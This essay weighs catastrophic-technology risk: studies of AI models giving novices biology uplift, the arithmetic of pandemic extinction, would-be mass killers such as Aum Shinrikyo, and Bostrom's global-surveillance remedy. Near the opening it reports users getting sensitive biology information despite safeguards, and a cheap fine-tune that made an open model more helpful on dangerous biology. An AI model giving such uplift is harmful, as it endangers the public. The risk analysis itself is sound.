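AI greatly improves novices' performance on written biology tests. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) tested 57 people with little or no experience of complex biology on problems from eight sets of questions and computer tasks. Some could use leading AI models of mid-2025, while others had only the internet. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without it (95 per cent confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts on three of the four sets for which the researchers had experts' scores, though the experts had no AI and only 15 to 30 minutes a question. The models often did better alone than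 when novices used them. Almost 90 per cent of participants said they had little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

But that study involved no laboratory work. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran the largest public trial of AI assistance in a real laboratory, described in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They randomly assigned 153 novices, mostly undergraduates, to work with AI and the internet or with the internet alone. The participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to complete tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. They had a fully equipped laboratory but no teacher or protocols, and the AI models ran without their usual safety filters.

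Only 4 of the 77 people with AI finished the three central tasks (5.2 per cent), compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). The AI group did slightly better on the intermediate steps. It was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps tracked, and 69 per cent of its members succeeded at growing cells, against 55 per cent of the other group. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups rated YouTube as their most useful resource, presumably because it shows people what to do with their hands.

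The trial is strong evidence that being able to answer questions about biology is different from being able to do it. It can't show that AI gives no help, because so few people finished. The data are consistent with AI cutting the completion rate by three-quarters or more than doubling it. The result also partly supports both sides of the debate about tacit skill. About 94 per cent of the beginners failed in eight weeks even with free equipment, but nine succeeded without anybody teaching them.

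Both studies used models that are well over a year old, and neither tested trained biologists. Someone who already has the practical skill might gain more than a beginner does from an AI that supplies ideas and diagnoses mistakes. The studies therefore don't refute Nielsen's judgement that bioengineering has put enormous destruction within reach of smaller actors, but they give reason to doubt that it has done so for his teenager.

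AI companies have mostly treated this uncertainty as a reason for caution. Anthropic's own trials found that AI notably helped novices plan how to acquire biological weapons. Zhang and colleagues say this result contributed to the stricter safeguards Anthropic applied to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. The company said then that it couldn't rule out that the model had reached the relevant danger level. Two months later, OpenAI placed its ChatGPT agent in its "High" category for biology, while stating that it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe harm. The International AI Safety Report, published in February 2026, noted that several developers had added safeguards because their tests couldn't rule out this danger. None of the companies claimed to have shown that a beginner could now make a weapon.

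These safeguards work only on the models that have them. Nielsen cites work by the biologist Kevin Esvelt, another author of the mirror-life warning, whose group spent a few hundred dollars to make a freely available model far more helpful on dangerous biology. The American policy of July 2026 leaves purely computational research largely unrestricted, but it sets up a group of officials to monitor the overlap between AI and biology.

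### Could one disease kill everyone?

No recorded disease has come close to ending humanity, and there are several reasons to think that none could. A pathogen that kills or disables people quickly gives them less time to infect others, and a change that improves one of its traits often damages another. Nielsen replies that each of the most worrying traits already exists in some virus, and that people are getting better at engineering combinations of traits. He concedes that nobody knows whether a single virus could have them all. A designer could make a virus that evolution wouldn't favour, but it would start evolving again as soon as it began to spread, and the designer couldn't control the result.

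People also differ in their genes and past infections, so some would probably resist almost any pathogen. Others would escape by luck. In the simplest textbook model, a disease that each patient passes to two others at the start dies out after infecting about 80 per cent of the population, even if nobody tries to avoid it. In reality, people would stay at home once they saw others dying, and doctors would look for treatments and vaccines.

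Some people live on remote islands or in isolated settlements, and extinction would require the disease to reach every one of these groups. Suppose there are 1,000 of them and each has a 99 per cent chance of infection, independently of the rest. The chance that all are infected is

0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.00004

or about one in 23,000. Islands that depend on the same supply ships aren't independent, so the real chance would be higher. But even a disease that killed 99.9 per cent of humanity would leave about 8 million people. Whether they could rebuild is a separate matter, and Nielsen warns that war and failing infrastructure would kill many who survived the infection.

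These arguments work well against a virus that passes from person to person, but they are weaker against mirror bacteria if the 2024 warning is right. If the immune system missed such bacteria altogether, differences in people's immunity would offer little protection. A bacterium that lived in soil and water wouldn't have to keep its victims alive to spread, and it could still be there when an isolated group came out of hiding. It might also attack crops. That is why some biologists worry more about this hypothetical organism than about any known disease, and why the doubts about its food supply matter so much.

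Bostrom's threshold is far easier to reach than extinction. A disease that infected half the world and killed 30 per cent of those infected would reach it, by killing 15 per cent of humanity. The Black Death may have done so in the fourteenth century. By common but very rough estimates, it killed at least 75 million of the world's about 450 million people, or around 17 per cent. Medicine and sanitation are much better now, but people also travel further and faster.

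A disease that killed fewer people could still meet Bostrom's economic test, a fall of more than half in world output for over a decade, if outbreaks kept returning and people were afraid to work together. Good medicine and trade-offs between a pathogen's traits make all these outcomes less likely. The survival of a few million people on remote islands would be enough to prevent extinction, but it wouldn't prevent 1.2 billion deaths elsewhere.

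## Whether anyone would carry it out

A recipe for ruin does no harm unless somebody carries it out, deliberately or by accident. Hardly anyone would do so deliberately, since a person who destroyed the world would lose everything too. Bostrom thinks this protects the world much less than it seems to, because people vary so much in character and circumstances that for almost any act, however cruel or self-defeating, a few people will choose it. Someone might destroy a city out of ideological hatred, for revenge or because of a delusion.

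Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to this apocalyptic residual and that no punishment would deter them. With about 8.2 billion people alive, that would be more than 8,000 people.

### How many people want it

Bostrom offers no data for this figure. He also applies it to people who would destroy one city, and presumably far fewer would kill everyone. He makes a similar point about computer hackers. Some have shut down cities' services to extort money, but he says that surely far fewer people would use or threaten to use a nuclear weapon.

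Airline pilots provide a very rough check, because many of them could kill more than a hundred people if they were willing to die too. Since the early 1990s, investigators have blamed about five airliner crashes, including the Germanwings crash, on a pilot's deliberate act, though not everyone accepts all five findings. If there were an average of 200,000 airline pilots over those 30 years, that is one such crash for every 1.2 million years of pilots' work. So a yearly rate of around one in a million is realistic for killing a planeload of people, even in a profession that screens its members. It's much less clear that the rate would be as high for killing billions.

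There has been little direct research. Torres (2016), in *Who would destroy the world?*, found surprisingly little discussion of who would destroy the world if they had the means. A later chapter by Torres, *Maniacs, Misanthropes, and Omnicidal Terrorists*, distinguishes four aims: killing a large part of humanity, destroying civilisation, starting an apocalyptic war and causing extinction. Many dangerous people have only one of these aims, so any count of such people depends on which aims it includes. Ted Kaczynski, the American mathematician known as the Unabomber, wanted to destroy industrial civilisation but not to exterminate humanity. If he had succeeded, the destruction would easily have met Bostrom's threshold.

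Kallenborn and Ackerman (2023), in *Existential Terrorism*, think it almost certain that at least a handful of the 8 billion people alive will decide to exterminate humanity. If a handful means eight, that is a thousandth of Bostrom's figure. They are somewhat reassured that an individual would currently struggle to do it alone. A group would have to share the aim, and few ideologies could unite one around it. The most plausible are the belief that a corrupt world must end to make way for a better one, an extreme environmentalism that regards humanity as a disease, and a form of utilitarianism that cares only about reducing suffering. Kallenborn and Ackerman know of no violent group that has adopted the utilitarian argument, and most believers in a coming apocalypse prepare themselves and wait.

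If one person in a million shared an attacker's aim, someone who knew 1,000 people would have about a one in 1,000 chance of knowing a potential partner. But the internet makes such people easier to find, and a cult leader can persuade followers to adopt the aim after they join.

### One success or hundreds

The more harm each willing person can do, the fewer it would take to destroy the world. In Bostrom's example, a year's work by a five-person team would produce one small bomb in "moderately easy nukes" and an agent that kills billions in "moderately easy bio-doom".

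Suppose, to use invented figures, that 100 teams try to build a bomb every year and ten succeed. If each bomb kills 50,000 people, 500,000 die each year, and it would take 2,400 years to reach the 1.2 billion deaths in Bostrom's definition. Fear might wreck the economy much sooner, but most cities would survive for a long time. If the ten teams had the biological agent instead, the first success could destroy civilisation. Even if the police stopped so many teams that only one succeeded every ten years on average, the chance of getting through 50 years without a disaster would be about 0.7 per cent (e⁻⁵).

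If a bomb were easy enough to make, hundreds of people might each destroy a city without knowing of one another. Bostrom expects the first attack to give other people the idea.

### The arithmetic of many capable people

Suppose that N people are able to cause a disaster, and that each has a chance p of trying and succeeding in any given year. If they act independently, the chance that none of them does it that year is

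(1 − p)ᴺ ≈ e^(−Np)

With p at one in a million, the results depend enormously on N:

| Capable people | Chance of disaster within a year | Median time until disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 per cent | 69 years |
| 100,000 | 9.5 per cent | 7 years |
| 1 million | 63 per cent | 8 months |
| 10 million | 99.995 per cent | 25 days |

In *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (2017), John Sotos models how long civilisations last using the same two quantities. Few people have ever had the power to end civilisation, but he warns that biotechnology may give it to thousands or millions. If E people or groups have the power and each has a yearly chance P of using it successfully, a civilisation's chance of surviving t years is about e^(−EPt). Its median lifetime is therefore about (ln 2)/(EP), or 0.7/(EP), years.

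Sotos was also interested in life elsewhere. Drake's equation, which estimates how many civilisations in the galaxy we might hear from, includes how long they last. If technology usually gives this power to a large share of a civilisation's members, few civilisations will last long enough for anyone to hear from them. Sotos used the number of people who had published scientific papers as a guide to E. This number is probably too high for the present, since people can publish biology research without being able to make something that would end civilisation.

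Bostrom's one in a million is too high for p, because p also includes the chances of trying and of succeeding. If one person in a million wants to do it, one in 100 of those tries in a given year, and one attempt in 100 works, p is one in 10 billion. The yearly risk would then be one in a million with 10,000 capable people, but about 55 per cent if all 8 billion people were capable.

These figures also assume that people act independently, which they don't. Everyone who followed a particular recipe would depend on the same instructions. If there were an even chance that the instructions didn't work, the yearly risk from 10 million capable people would be about 50 per cent, not 99.995 per cent. The value of p can also change after a failed attempt, since governments would react to it and criminals might learn from it.

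Killers also copy one another. Dario Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay on the dangers of AI, observes that serial killing was common in the 1970s and 1980s and that mass shootings became more common later, though no new technology explains the change. Whether copying makes things worse depends on how many attacks it takes to ruin the world. Suppose attacks average one per century. If they are independent, the chance of a century without one is 37 per cent. If they come in bursts of ten, with one burst every 1,000 years on average, it is 90 per cent. So if a single attack would end civilisation, bursts are safer than the same number of attacks spread out. If each attack is a bomb that destroys one city, bursts are more dangerous, because hundreds might go off before anyone could respond.

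### Halving the number of willing people

Bostrom thinks making fewer people want to cause a catastrophe would help surprisingly little. He estimates that halving the apocalyptic residual would reduce the risk from Type-1 vulnerabilities by only 5 or 10 per cent.

His reason is that nobody knows how destructive a new technology will be. If it lets an average person kill at least a million people, he considers it about equally likely that the number is a million, ten million, 100 million, a billion or everyone. Killing 1.2 billion people would take 1,200 attackers in the first case, and 120, 12, two and one in the others. His prior for the number of attackers needed is therefore roughly log-uniform, which means the number is about as likely to be between 1 and 10 as between 100 and 1,000.

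Let W be the number of people willing to attack. Civilisation is devastated if the number needed is W or less, and on a logarithmic scale the chance of that is proportional to log W. Halving W makes a difference only if the number needed is between W/2 and W. The share of the risk that this removes is

log 2 / log W

With 8,000 willing people, the result is 0.301/3.903, or 7.7 per cent. Bostrom's range of 5 to 10 per cent corresponds to a million willing people at the low end and 1,000 at the high end.

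The result depends on the residual being large. With only eight willing people, halving their number would remove a third of the risk. The result also depends on willing people being almost sure to succeed. If Np is 0.01 because most attempts fail, halving N cuts the yearly risk from about 1 per cent to 0.5 per cent. If Np is ten, halving N only cuts it from 99.995 to 99.3 per cent. So reducing the number of would-be attackers is well worth doing while mass destruction is still difficult, but would achieve very little once it became easy.

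### Aum Shinrikyo

The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo is the best real test of what such people can do. Much of what outsiders know about its biological weapons programme comes from *Aum Shinrikyo* (2011), by Yuki, Hough and colleagues. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy Secretary, led the team, which interviewed and wrote to former cult leaders.

Aum grew out of a yoga studio that Shoko Asahara opened in Tokyo in the mid-1980s. Bleek describes in *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* how Asahara first predicted an apocalypse that he and his followers could prevent, then one that only they would survive. In 1990 the cult spent millions of dollars on Japan's parliamentary elections and won hardly any votes. After that, its leaders decided to start the apocalypse themselves.

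By 1995 the cult had about 10,000 members in Japan. According to US Senate staff, most experts put its worldwide membership at 40,000 to 60,000, mainly in Russia. Many members had advanced scientific training. According to the Mackenzie Institute's *Terrorism Profiles*, the cult first made money from fees and publications, then expanded into chemicals, software and mining, and Japanese police concluded that it had more than $1 billion in assets at its height. It wanted chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and bought land in Australia to look for uranium. Several members went to Serbia to read Nikola Tesla's writings on earthquake machines.

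As far as anyone knows, the biological programme harmed nobody. Cult members accidentally exposed themselves to what it produced and stayed healthy. Bleek concludes that the programme had so many problems that it would probably have failed even if the cult had solved any one of them. The head of the programme had done doctoral research on viruses but lacked practical experience with bacteria, and the leaders lost interest in projects quickly. Asahara eventually decided that American warnings about bioterrorism were a trick to make groups like his waste their time.

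The chemical programme did kill people. On 20 March 1995 cult members released the nerve agent sarin in the Tokyo subway, killing at least 13 people and injuring thousands. Nielsen cites a historian's claim that police found enough sarin to kill more than four million. That figure, like the hydrogen bomb's score on the lethality index, is a theoretical capacity, and the cult killed far fewer people.

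A billion-dollar cult with trained scientists tried for years to make biological weapons without success, and sceptics can reasonably cite this. But its members kept trying after every failure, and they met little opposition. CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011) reports that Danzig called the police remarkably lax, although even light policing disrupted the work. In 1990, the cult dismantled its weapons facilities because it feared a raid after the police arrested three leaders over a land purchase. Danzig's team compares the danger from such groups to Russian roulette, in which many chambers are harmless "but some chambers are loaded" (quoted in CNAS 2011).

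Aum shows that an organised group can want to end the world and work towards it for years. We can't infer from the cult's failure how safe the world would be if a recipe for ruin existed, because the recipe would remove most of the difficulties that defeated it.

The case also gives some evidence of the residual's size. Only about a dozen members of the inner circle personally carried out attacks and other serious crimes, and most followers apparently knew nothing about them. In a country of about 125 million, a dozen is roughly one person in ten million, a tenth of Bostrom's figure. The true share could be higher, because this count leaves out anyone who had the same wish but no leader, money or plan.

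However, the dozen had not set out to be killers. In 1988 they secretly disposed of the body of a follower who had drowned by accident. The following year they killed one of his friends, who wanted to leave, and then a lawyer, the lawyer's wife and their baby son. Bleek thinks each crime made the next one easier and made it harder to leave. A persuasive leader can therefore add to the residual, so it is not a fixed share of any population.

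Aum also led to some poor forecasts. *A review of the question of WMD terrorism* (2019) notes that several American public figures and political scientists predicted a mass-casualty attack with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons within five or ten years. About 25 years later, no such attack had caused a disaster on the scale they feared. This is good evidence that these attacks are harder or less attractive than the forecasters believed, but the risk could still be substantial. If the chance of an attack were 11 per cent a year, there would be about a 5 per cent chance of going 25 years without one.

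### Ability and motive

Nielsen thinks more people want to end the world than is commonly assumed, but that they are usually not very competent. He worries that superintelligence would increase "the supply of apocalyptic competence".

Amodei, who runs Anthropic, made a similar argument in a January 2026 essay. He thinks the ability to commit mass murder and the motive for it may be negatively correlated. Someone who could release a plague today probably has a doctorate in molecular biology, a promising career, a disciplined personality and a lot to lose. There are rare exceptions, such as Kaczynski, who evaded the FBI for nearly 20 years, and the biodefence researcher Bruce Ivins, who seems to have been behind the 2001 anthrax attacks. A disturbed loner is more likely to want to kill many people, but can't do much more than carry out a shooting. Amodei fears that AI will give the loner the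 expert's abilities.

If he is right, counting capable people understates how much the danger would grow. Suppose, to use invented figures, that a million people now have the skill and one in ten million of them has the motive. The expected number with both is 0.1. Now suppose AI gives the skill to all 8 billion people, and one in a million of them has the motive. The expected number with both rises to 8,000, which is an 80,000-fold increase, while the number of capable people grows only 8,000-fold.

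One objection is that many terrorists are fairly well educated, which suggests that ability and motive often go together. Amodei replies that when attacks are difficult, the people who succeed will be capable ones, even if most people with the motive aren't. That's fair, but it also means we can't learn from studies of successful terrorists whether ability and motive are negatively correlated. Researchers would have to compare how common the motive is among skilled and unskilled people, which would be very hard because the motive is so rare.

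Amodei finds another objection stronger, that having the means to kill millions doesn't make someone want to use them. Biological attacks may not appeal to disturbed people, since the attacker could easily become infected, couldn't choose the victims and wouldn't be acting out a military fantasy. The work might also take months, and few such people have the patience. He still considers this "very flimsy protection", because the kinds of violence that attract such people change, and ideological terrorists can be patient, as the hijackers of September 11 were.

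It is unclear how much AI has weakened the link so far. Amodei says that Anthropic's measurements in mid-2025 suggested AI might be doubling or tripling the likelihood of success in several relevant areas. Hong and colleagues found no clear benefit in their laboratory trial of models from the same period, but the trial was too small to rule out a doubling, so both findings could be right. If Np were one in 10,000, tripling p would raise the yearly risk to only three in 10,000. The risk would grow much more if AI could guide people with no training through the whole process, because N might then rise from thousands to millions.

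Even then, Amodei doubts that an attack would happen as soon as it became widely possible. He expects the risk to add up across millions of people over a few years. If the yearly risk were 1 per cent, the first five years would have a 95 per cent chance of passing without a disaster, so a quiet start would be very little evidence that nobody wanted to carry out an attack.

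## Stopping every attempt through surveillance and world governance

If a few people would carry out a recipe for ruin whatever the punishment, somebody has to stop each of them before they finish. Bostrom concludes that a general defence against black balls needs preventive policing and global governance, both stronger than any society has. The policing would have to be good enough to intercept anybody who starts preparing an act of mass destruction. The governance would have to be strong enough to make every state do that policing, and to keep states from using such weapons themselves.

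He reaches this conclusion by ruling out the alternatives. Halting invention everywhere is unrealistic, and he thinks the resulting permanent stagnation would itself be a catastrophe. Changing people's motives fails if one remaining attacker is enough to destroy the world. Secrecy at best delays the problem, because other people will rediscover the secret. Deterrence doesn't work on the apocalyptic residual. Removing the ingredients works only when they are rare.

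This reasoning applies to a defence that must work against any black ball. A specific black ball may have its own remedy, just as controlling fissile material is a remedy for nuclear weapons.

### Why no state could opt out

A single country without the necessary policing could make every other country's policing ineffective. Bostrom considers a biological agent that could kill billions after one malicious use. A state that refused to monitor its citizens, perhaps because its constitution protected their privacy, would then resemble a failed state that shelters pirates, even if it was otherwise well governed. If each of about 195 states had an independent 99 per cent chance of complying, the chance that all of them did would be 14 per cent (0.99¹⁹⁵).

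The world government he has in mind could be quite narrow. It would need to prevent wars between great powers and control the most dangerous technologies, but could leave most other matters to states. The argument also doesn't require it to be democratic. In theory, he says, a single superpower would be enough if it were so dominant that it could impose a solution on everyone else in an emergency.

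Policing without global governance might even make war more dangerous. Bostrom points out that the bloodiest wars between states have depended on governments' ability to tax, conscript and persuade their people, and better surveillance would add to that ability.

### The High-tech Panopticon

Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon" to show what very intensive policing could look like. The name refers to Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which a guard could watch any inmate at any time. In Bostrom's scenario, everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in all directions. The tag continuously uploads encrypted video and sound, and AI programs classify what the wearer is doing from hand movements, nearby objects and other clues.

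If something looks suspicious, the program sends the recording to a monitoring station, where a "freedom officer" watches and listens. The officer can ask the wearer to explain, or send an inspector, a police unit or a drone. Police may arrest people who ignore repeated warnings. People may take the tag off only in places that have enough sensors of their own, including most buildings and cars. The system blurs intimate parts of the body and can hide faces and names until an investigation needs them, and software and human supervisors monitor the officers. Bostrom chose the Orwellian names to remind readers how else a government might use such a system.

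How well surveillance would work depends on the recipe. Nielsen's teenager needs a month, which gives the officers some time, but they must also tell the work apart from cooking or a school project. A program can recognise a recipe reliably only if somebody has specified what to look for. The officers would need to know too, and they might leak it; Szilard couldn't keep a secret among a handful of physicists. Against a recipe that only the attacker knew, the system would have to rely on spotting odd behaviour.

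### What it would cost

Bostrom says that if monitoring one person for a year cost about $140, monitoring everyone would take less than 1 per cent of world GDP. This is still true. The US Census Bureau's *World Population Day* (2026) gives a projected population of 8.2 billion for July 2026, and Voronoi's *The World’s 50 Largest Economies by GDP in 2026*, which uses IMF projections, puts world output at $123.6 trillion. The bill would be

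8.2 billion × $140 ≈ $1.15 trillion

or 0.93 per cent of output. Using the higher population estimate of 8.3 billion in JIRCAS's *The Changing Global Population Landscape* (2026) raises this only to 0.94 per cent.

But the $140 is an assumption. Bostrom doesn't estimate the system's cost, and says only that cheaper cameras, storage and computing may soon make it affordable. The $140 comes to 38 cents per person per day, which has to cover the tag, the data and the officers. The total depends heavily on how often the software raises an alarm. Suppose, to use invented figures, that officers are watching one wearer in 1,000 at any moment, that each post takes five officers to staff around the clock, and that each officer costs $20,000 a year. The 41 million officers would then cost $820 billion a year, or $100 of the $140 per person. If they watched only one wearer in 10,000, they would cost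 $10 per person.

In a country that produces $700 per person a year, the average cost of $140 per person would be a fifth of the economy, so richer countries would have to cover most of it. Bostrom thinks that at this price the system would probably save money overall, because it would nearly eliminate many crimes and so reduce spending on police, courts and prisons.

### False alarms

Bostrom says little about innocent people the system would flag by mistake. He does expect that if a few great cities were destroyed, the public would probably support jailing a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. He doesn't ask whether a detector could achieve even that ratio, which would be hard because plotters are so rare.

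Suppose that one person in a million is preparing an attack, which makes 8,200 people. A detector assesses everyone once a year. It flags 99 per cent of the plotters and correctly clears 99.9 per cent of everyone else. The people it flags are

8,200 × 0.99 ≈ 8,100 plotters

8.2 billion × 0.001 ≈ 8.2 million innocent people

or about 1,000 innocent people for each plotter. Someone the detector flags has only about a 0.1 per cent chance of being guilty, although the detector is right about 99.9 per cent of people. To get down to a hundred to one, it could wrongly flag only about one innocent person in 10,000. A freedom tag would also be making judgements all day long. If the same error rate applied to each day instead of each year, there would be 8.2 million false alarms daily.

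A second check would greatly reduce the number of false alarms. In one variation, Bostrom suggests removing identifying details from a suspicious recording and sending it to 100 randomly chosen citizens. The authorities would see it only if at least ten thought it deserved investigation. If each citizen had an independent 5 per cent chance of being wrongly suspicious, about 3 per cent of the innocent recordings would go through, and the 8.2 million false alarms would fall to about 230,000. The real number would probably be higher, because a scene that misleads one viewer will tend to mislead others. Still, most false alarms might lead to nothing worse than an awkward conversation for the wearer. They are a stronger argument against jailing everyone the software flags than against using the software at all.

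The plotters it misses are a bigger problem. The detector in this example misses 82, and one would be enough to carry out a recipe for ruin. To have less than a 1 per cent chance of missing anybody, it could miss no more than about one plotter in 820,000. The simplest way to miss fewer is to flag people on weaker evidence, which means flagging more innocent people. If a plot took a month, the detector would have 30 daily chances to notice it, but a plotter who has learned to look innocent on the first day will probably look innocent on the other 29.

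### Building it before anyone needs it

Most people would presumably want to see a real danger before they accepted such measures. Bostrom doubts that waiting would leave enough time. He imagines a leading laboratory publishing a paper and, a week later, a blogger who wants more readers explaining how anybody could use the result for mass destruction. There might then be only hours or days of warning, but the surveillance system would take many years to build, and winning political support would take more time.

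International agreement could take even longer. During the Cold War, both superpowers accepted that nuclear war might destroy them. They could have greatly reduced the danger by scrapping most of their weapons, but decades of effort produced only limited disarmament. With a recipe for ruin, governments would also face Szilard's dilemma, because explaining why they needed a treaty could spread the secret.

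Bostrom therefore considers building the system in advance and keeping it on standby. He admits this would risk "turnkey totalitarianism", since a later government could switch it on. As one safeguard, he suggests designing the system so that several independent parties must agree before it operates, and each party sees only the information it needs. He also argues that starting the project carefully in calm times might prevent people from starting a much cruder one in a panic.

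However, a system on standby would have an unknown error rate, because nobody can measure its false alarms without watching real people. It's also unclear whether building one would do more good than harm. Suppose, with invented figures, that would-be tyrants have a 0.5 per cent chance each year of taking control of the system, or about 22 per cent over 50 years. Suppose also that a recipe has a 20 per cent chance of appearing in that time, and that the system would then prevent disaster in half of cases. Building the system would have a 10 per cent chance of averting a disaster and a 22 per cent chance of causing a tyranny, so it would be worthwhile only if the disaster were at least 2.2 times as bad as the tyranny. That is plausible if the tyranny lasts ten years, but much less so if it never ends.

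Bostrom says that the vulnerable world hypothesis gives people a reason to favour more surveillance and stronger global governance, and that the strength of this reason is roughly proportional to the probability that the hypothesis is true. Other considerations might outweigh it, and he doesn't judge whether the system would be worth it overall. He hardly discusses the drawbacks because he thinks they are well known, but he warns readers not to conclude that he finds them weak. Some critics have still read him as recommending the Panopticon. That mistake is easy to make because he states in his summary for policymakers that a general defence would need real-time surveillance of the whole world.

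### A government with no neighbours

Bostrom lists several drawbacks himself. Surveillance could protect a despot from rebellion, or help an intolerant majority suppress unpopular ways of life. People who knew everything they did was recorded might become timid and conventional. A world government would also be a single point of failure. If a harmful ideology or interest group captured it, it might never allow anyone to try an alternative, and nobody could point to a better-run country elsewhere.

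A world government that turned on its own people would have no neighbour to overthrow it. The Khmer Rouge government caused the deaths of roughly a fifth of Cambodia's people between 1975 and 1979, by common estimates, and it fell because Vietnam invaded. A fifth of today's world population is about 1.6 billion people, and exceeds the 15 per cent threshold in Bostrom's definition of catastrophe. A global surveillance state could therefore cause a catastrophe of the kind it was meant to prevent.

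Bostrom briefly considers governments that kill their own people on this scale. At present, he notes, a ruler who did so would usually provoke a revolt and wreck the economy. AI police and robot workers could remove both restraints, but rulers who had them would also have less to gain from killing, because they would already be secure and rich. This is somewhat reassuring about rulers who want power or money, but much less so about rulers like the Khmer Rouge, who killed largely for ideology.

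Maxwell Tabarrok argues that a global surveillance state would probably increase the total risk. It would have to stay in power indefinitely to do its job, so it would have strong reasons to crush dissent, blame scapegoats and suppress any invention that might shift power away from it. He expects at least 15 per cent of people to resist it strongly, in which case executing its opponents could itself be a catastrophe. The state would also look for dangerous weapons of its own, and it would connect an AI that watches everybody to armed police, which would be dangerous if the AI malfunctioned.

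He adds that a government able to solve a problem may not want to. Many states subsidise farming and fossil fuels, despite long-standing criticism from economists, because the people who benefit are well organised. This is a fair warning about how a world government would handle ordinary questions. Because nuclear powers have handled the security of their fissile material much better than farm policy, it is weaker evidence about how a world government would handle threats to its rulers' own lives.

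On Overcoming Bias, Hanson objects more generally that Bostrom looks for unnoticed benefits of strong governance but treats its harms as already familiar. Hanson thinks people should search equally hard for unfamiliar harms. Bostrom can answer that he never claimed to have weighed everything, but then his readers should be slow to act on his argument until someone has searched for those harms.

The Panopticon might cause one such harm by collecting recipes. Its tags would film every laboratory bench and computer screen, so anyone who stole the recordings could search them for the world's most dangerous discoveries.

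### Whether freedom would do better

Tabarrok's alternative is to defend what he calls Enlightenment values, meaning political liberty and technological progress. He thinks most dangerous inventions have an antidote, such as a cheap vaccine against an engineered disease. If so, faster progress shortens the time between the danger and its antidote. Suppose a dangerous technology would arrive in 20 years at the current pace, and its antidote in 30. If progress were twice as fast, they would arrive in 10 and 15 years, and the world would be exposed for five years instead of ten.

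One weakness of the argument is that it relies on every danger having an affordable antidote, which is much of what the two sides disagree about. Another is that inventing an antidote doesn't protect people until they receive it. A vaccine has to reach billions of people to stop an attacker who needs to succeed only once, and doubling the speed of research doesn't double the speed of vaccination. Even so, Tabarrok is right to compare today's disorderly world with the world government people would really get, with the usual lobbying and mistakes. He also accepts that more modest international policing of the most dangerous technologies might help.

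In *The Case for Tyranny*, the philosopher Michael Huemer (2020) turns to surveillance much more reluctantly. He expects technology to keep becoming more powerful and cheaper to use until one person can destroy everything, and he thinks someone would do it the next day. Until he considered this argument, he had thought there were no very strong arguments against libertarianism.

Huemer lists three responses and leaves a fourth blank for readers to fill in. First, governments could restrict the most dangerous technologies, but they may not be able to foresee which ones those are. Second, people could build defences, but destruction is usually cheaper. His example is Robert McNamara, the American defence secretary, who told the Soviets that if they built a missile shield, the United States would build more missiles. Third, society could keep everybody under constant observation, especially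 government officials.

One person objected that the state has been the best tool yet invented for killing whole populations. Huemer agreed, but said this didn't help with lone attackers. Another suggested that by the time one person could destroy a planet, people might live on many planets. Huemer replied that we seem much closer to developing such weapons than to settling other planets.

His prediction takes a trend to its furthest limit, and the sceptics' figures on lone killers show no sign of such a trend so far. He also relies on the size of the stakes. If humanity lasted another million years with 8 billion people living 80 years each, there would be

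8 billion × 1,000,000 / 80 = 100 trillion

future lives, so even a one in a million chance of extinction would cost 100 million lives on average. But the same calculation counts against tyranny. If a permanent world state had a one in a million chance of leading to extinction, that would also cost 100 million lives. The enormous stakes can't decide between freedom and surveillance unless someone has an idea of the probabilities.

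Huemer also says that the Soviet bloc had very little crime because the state constantly spied on people. Some readers disputed this. One, whose parents had travelled there, reported hardly any violence but a huge amount of bribery and theft of state property. This is only an anecdote, but it suggests that a police state can deter some crimes without coming close to stopping them all.

### Surveillance that learns only what it must

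Nielsen has looked for a middle way. He thinks Bostrom's remedy is extreme and best considered only if the hypothesis is very likely true and a catastrophic technology is about to arrive. But he also thinks people reject surveillance too quickly. He says Apple knows far more about him than the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, knew about most citizens, and he would like to know why large technology companies still seem to have done individuals surprisingly little harm.

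He proposes developing "provably beneficial surveillance", which would detect and suppress catastrophic threats while guaranteeing liberties at least as good as today's. He uses "provably" to mean very strong guarantees, with mathematical proof where possible, since nobody can prove a theorem about how officials will behave. He is encouraged by how badly people have designed surveillance in the past. Most systems have had little outside oversight and no competition, so many obvious improvements remain untried. In a 2018 talk, Ben Garfinkel had similarly asked whether people could get more of the benefits of surveillance without more of its drawbacks.

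By 2026 Nielsen had a clearer principle, that technology or the laws of nature should protect the people under surveillance, so that they don't have to trust whoever is in charge. He mentions two promising examples, screening DNA orders and inspecting nuclear weapons.

Companies that make DNA to order can check each order against a list of dangerous sequences. But customers may want to keep their research private, and the list is too risky to publish. Homomorphic encryption avoids both problems by letting a computer calculate with encrypted data without decrypting it. For example, suppose a code writes each number x as 2ˣ, so that 3 becomes 8 and 4 becomes 16. A clerk who multiplies 8 by 16 gets 128, or 2⁷, which is the code for 7. The clerk has added 3 and 4 without decoding either. Anybody could break this code, but real schemes use codes that nobody can read without the key. With such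 a scheme, a computer can compare an encrypted order with an encrypted list and report only whether they match.

Weapons inspectors have a similar problem. They want to confirm that an object is a real nuclear warhead before a government dismantles it, but the government won't reveal the design. A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. In one physical version, inspectors send radiation through the object into a row of detectors. The owner secretly sets each detector's starting count so that a real warhead will bring them all to the same total, say 1,000. If a real warhead would add 300 at one detector, that detector starts at 700. Since a real warhead makes every detector read about 1,000, the inspectors learn nothing about its shape from the readings. A fake that adds 450 at the detector that started at 700 gives a reading of 1,150.

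The owner could cheat by choosing the detectors' starting counts to suit the fake. To prevent this, the inspectors also test a warhead they have good reason to believe is real, perhaps one they picked at random from a deployed missile. The owner prepares two sets of detectors, and the inspectors decide at random which set to use on which object. An owner who cheats has a 50 per cent chance of being caught in each round, and so less than a 0.1 per cent chance of getting through ten rounds.

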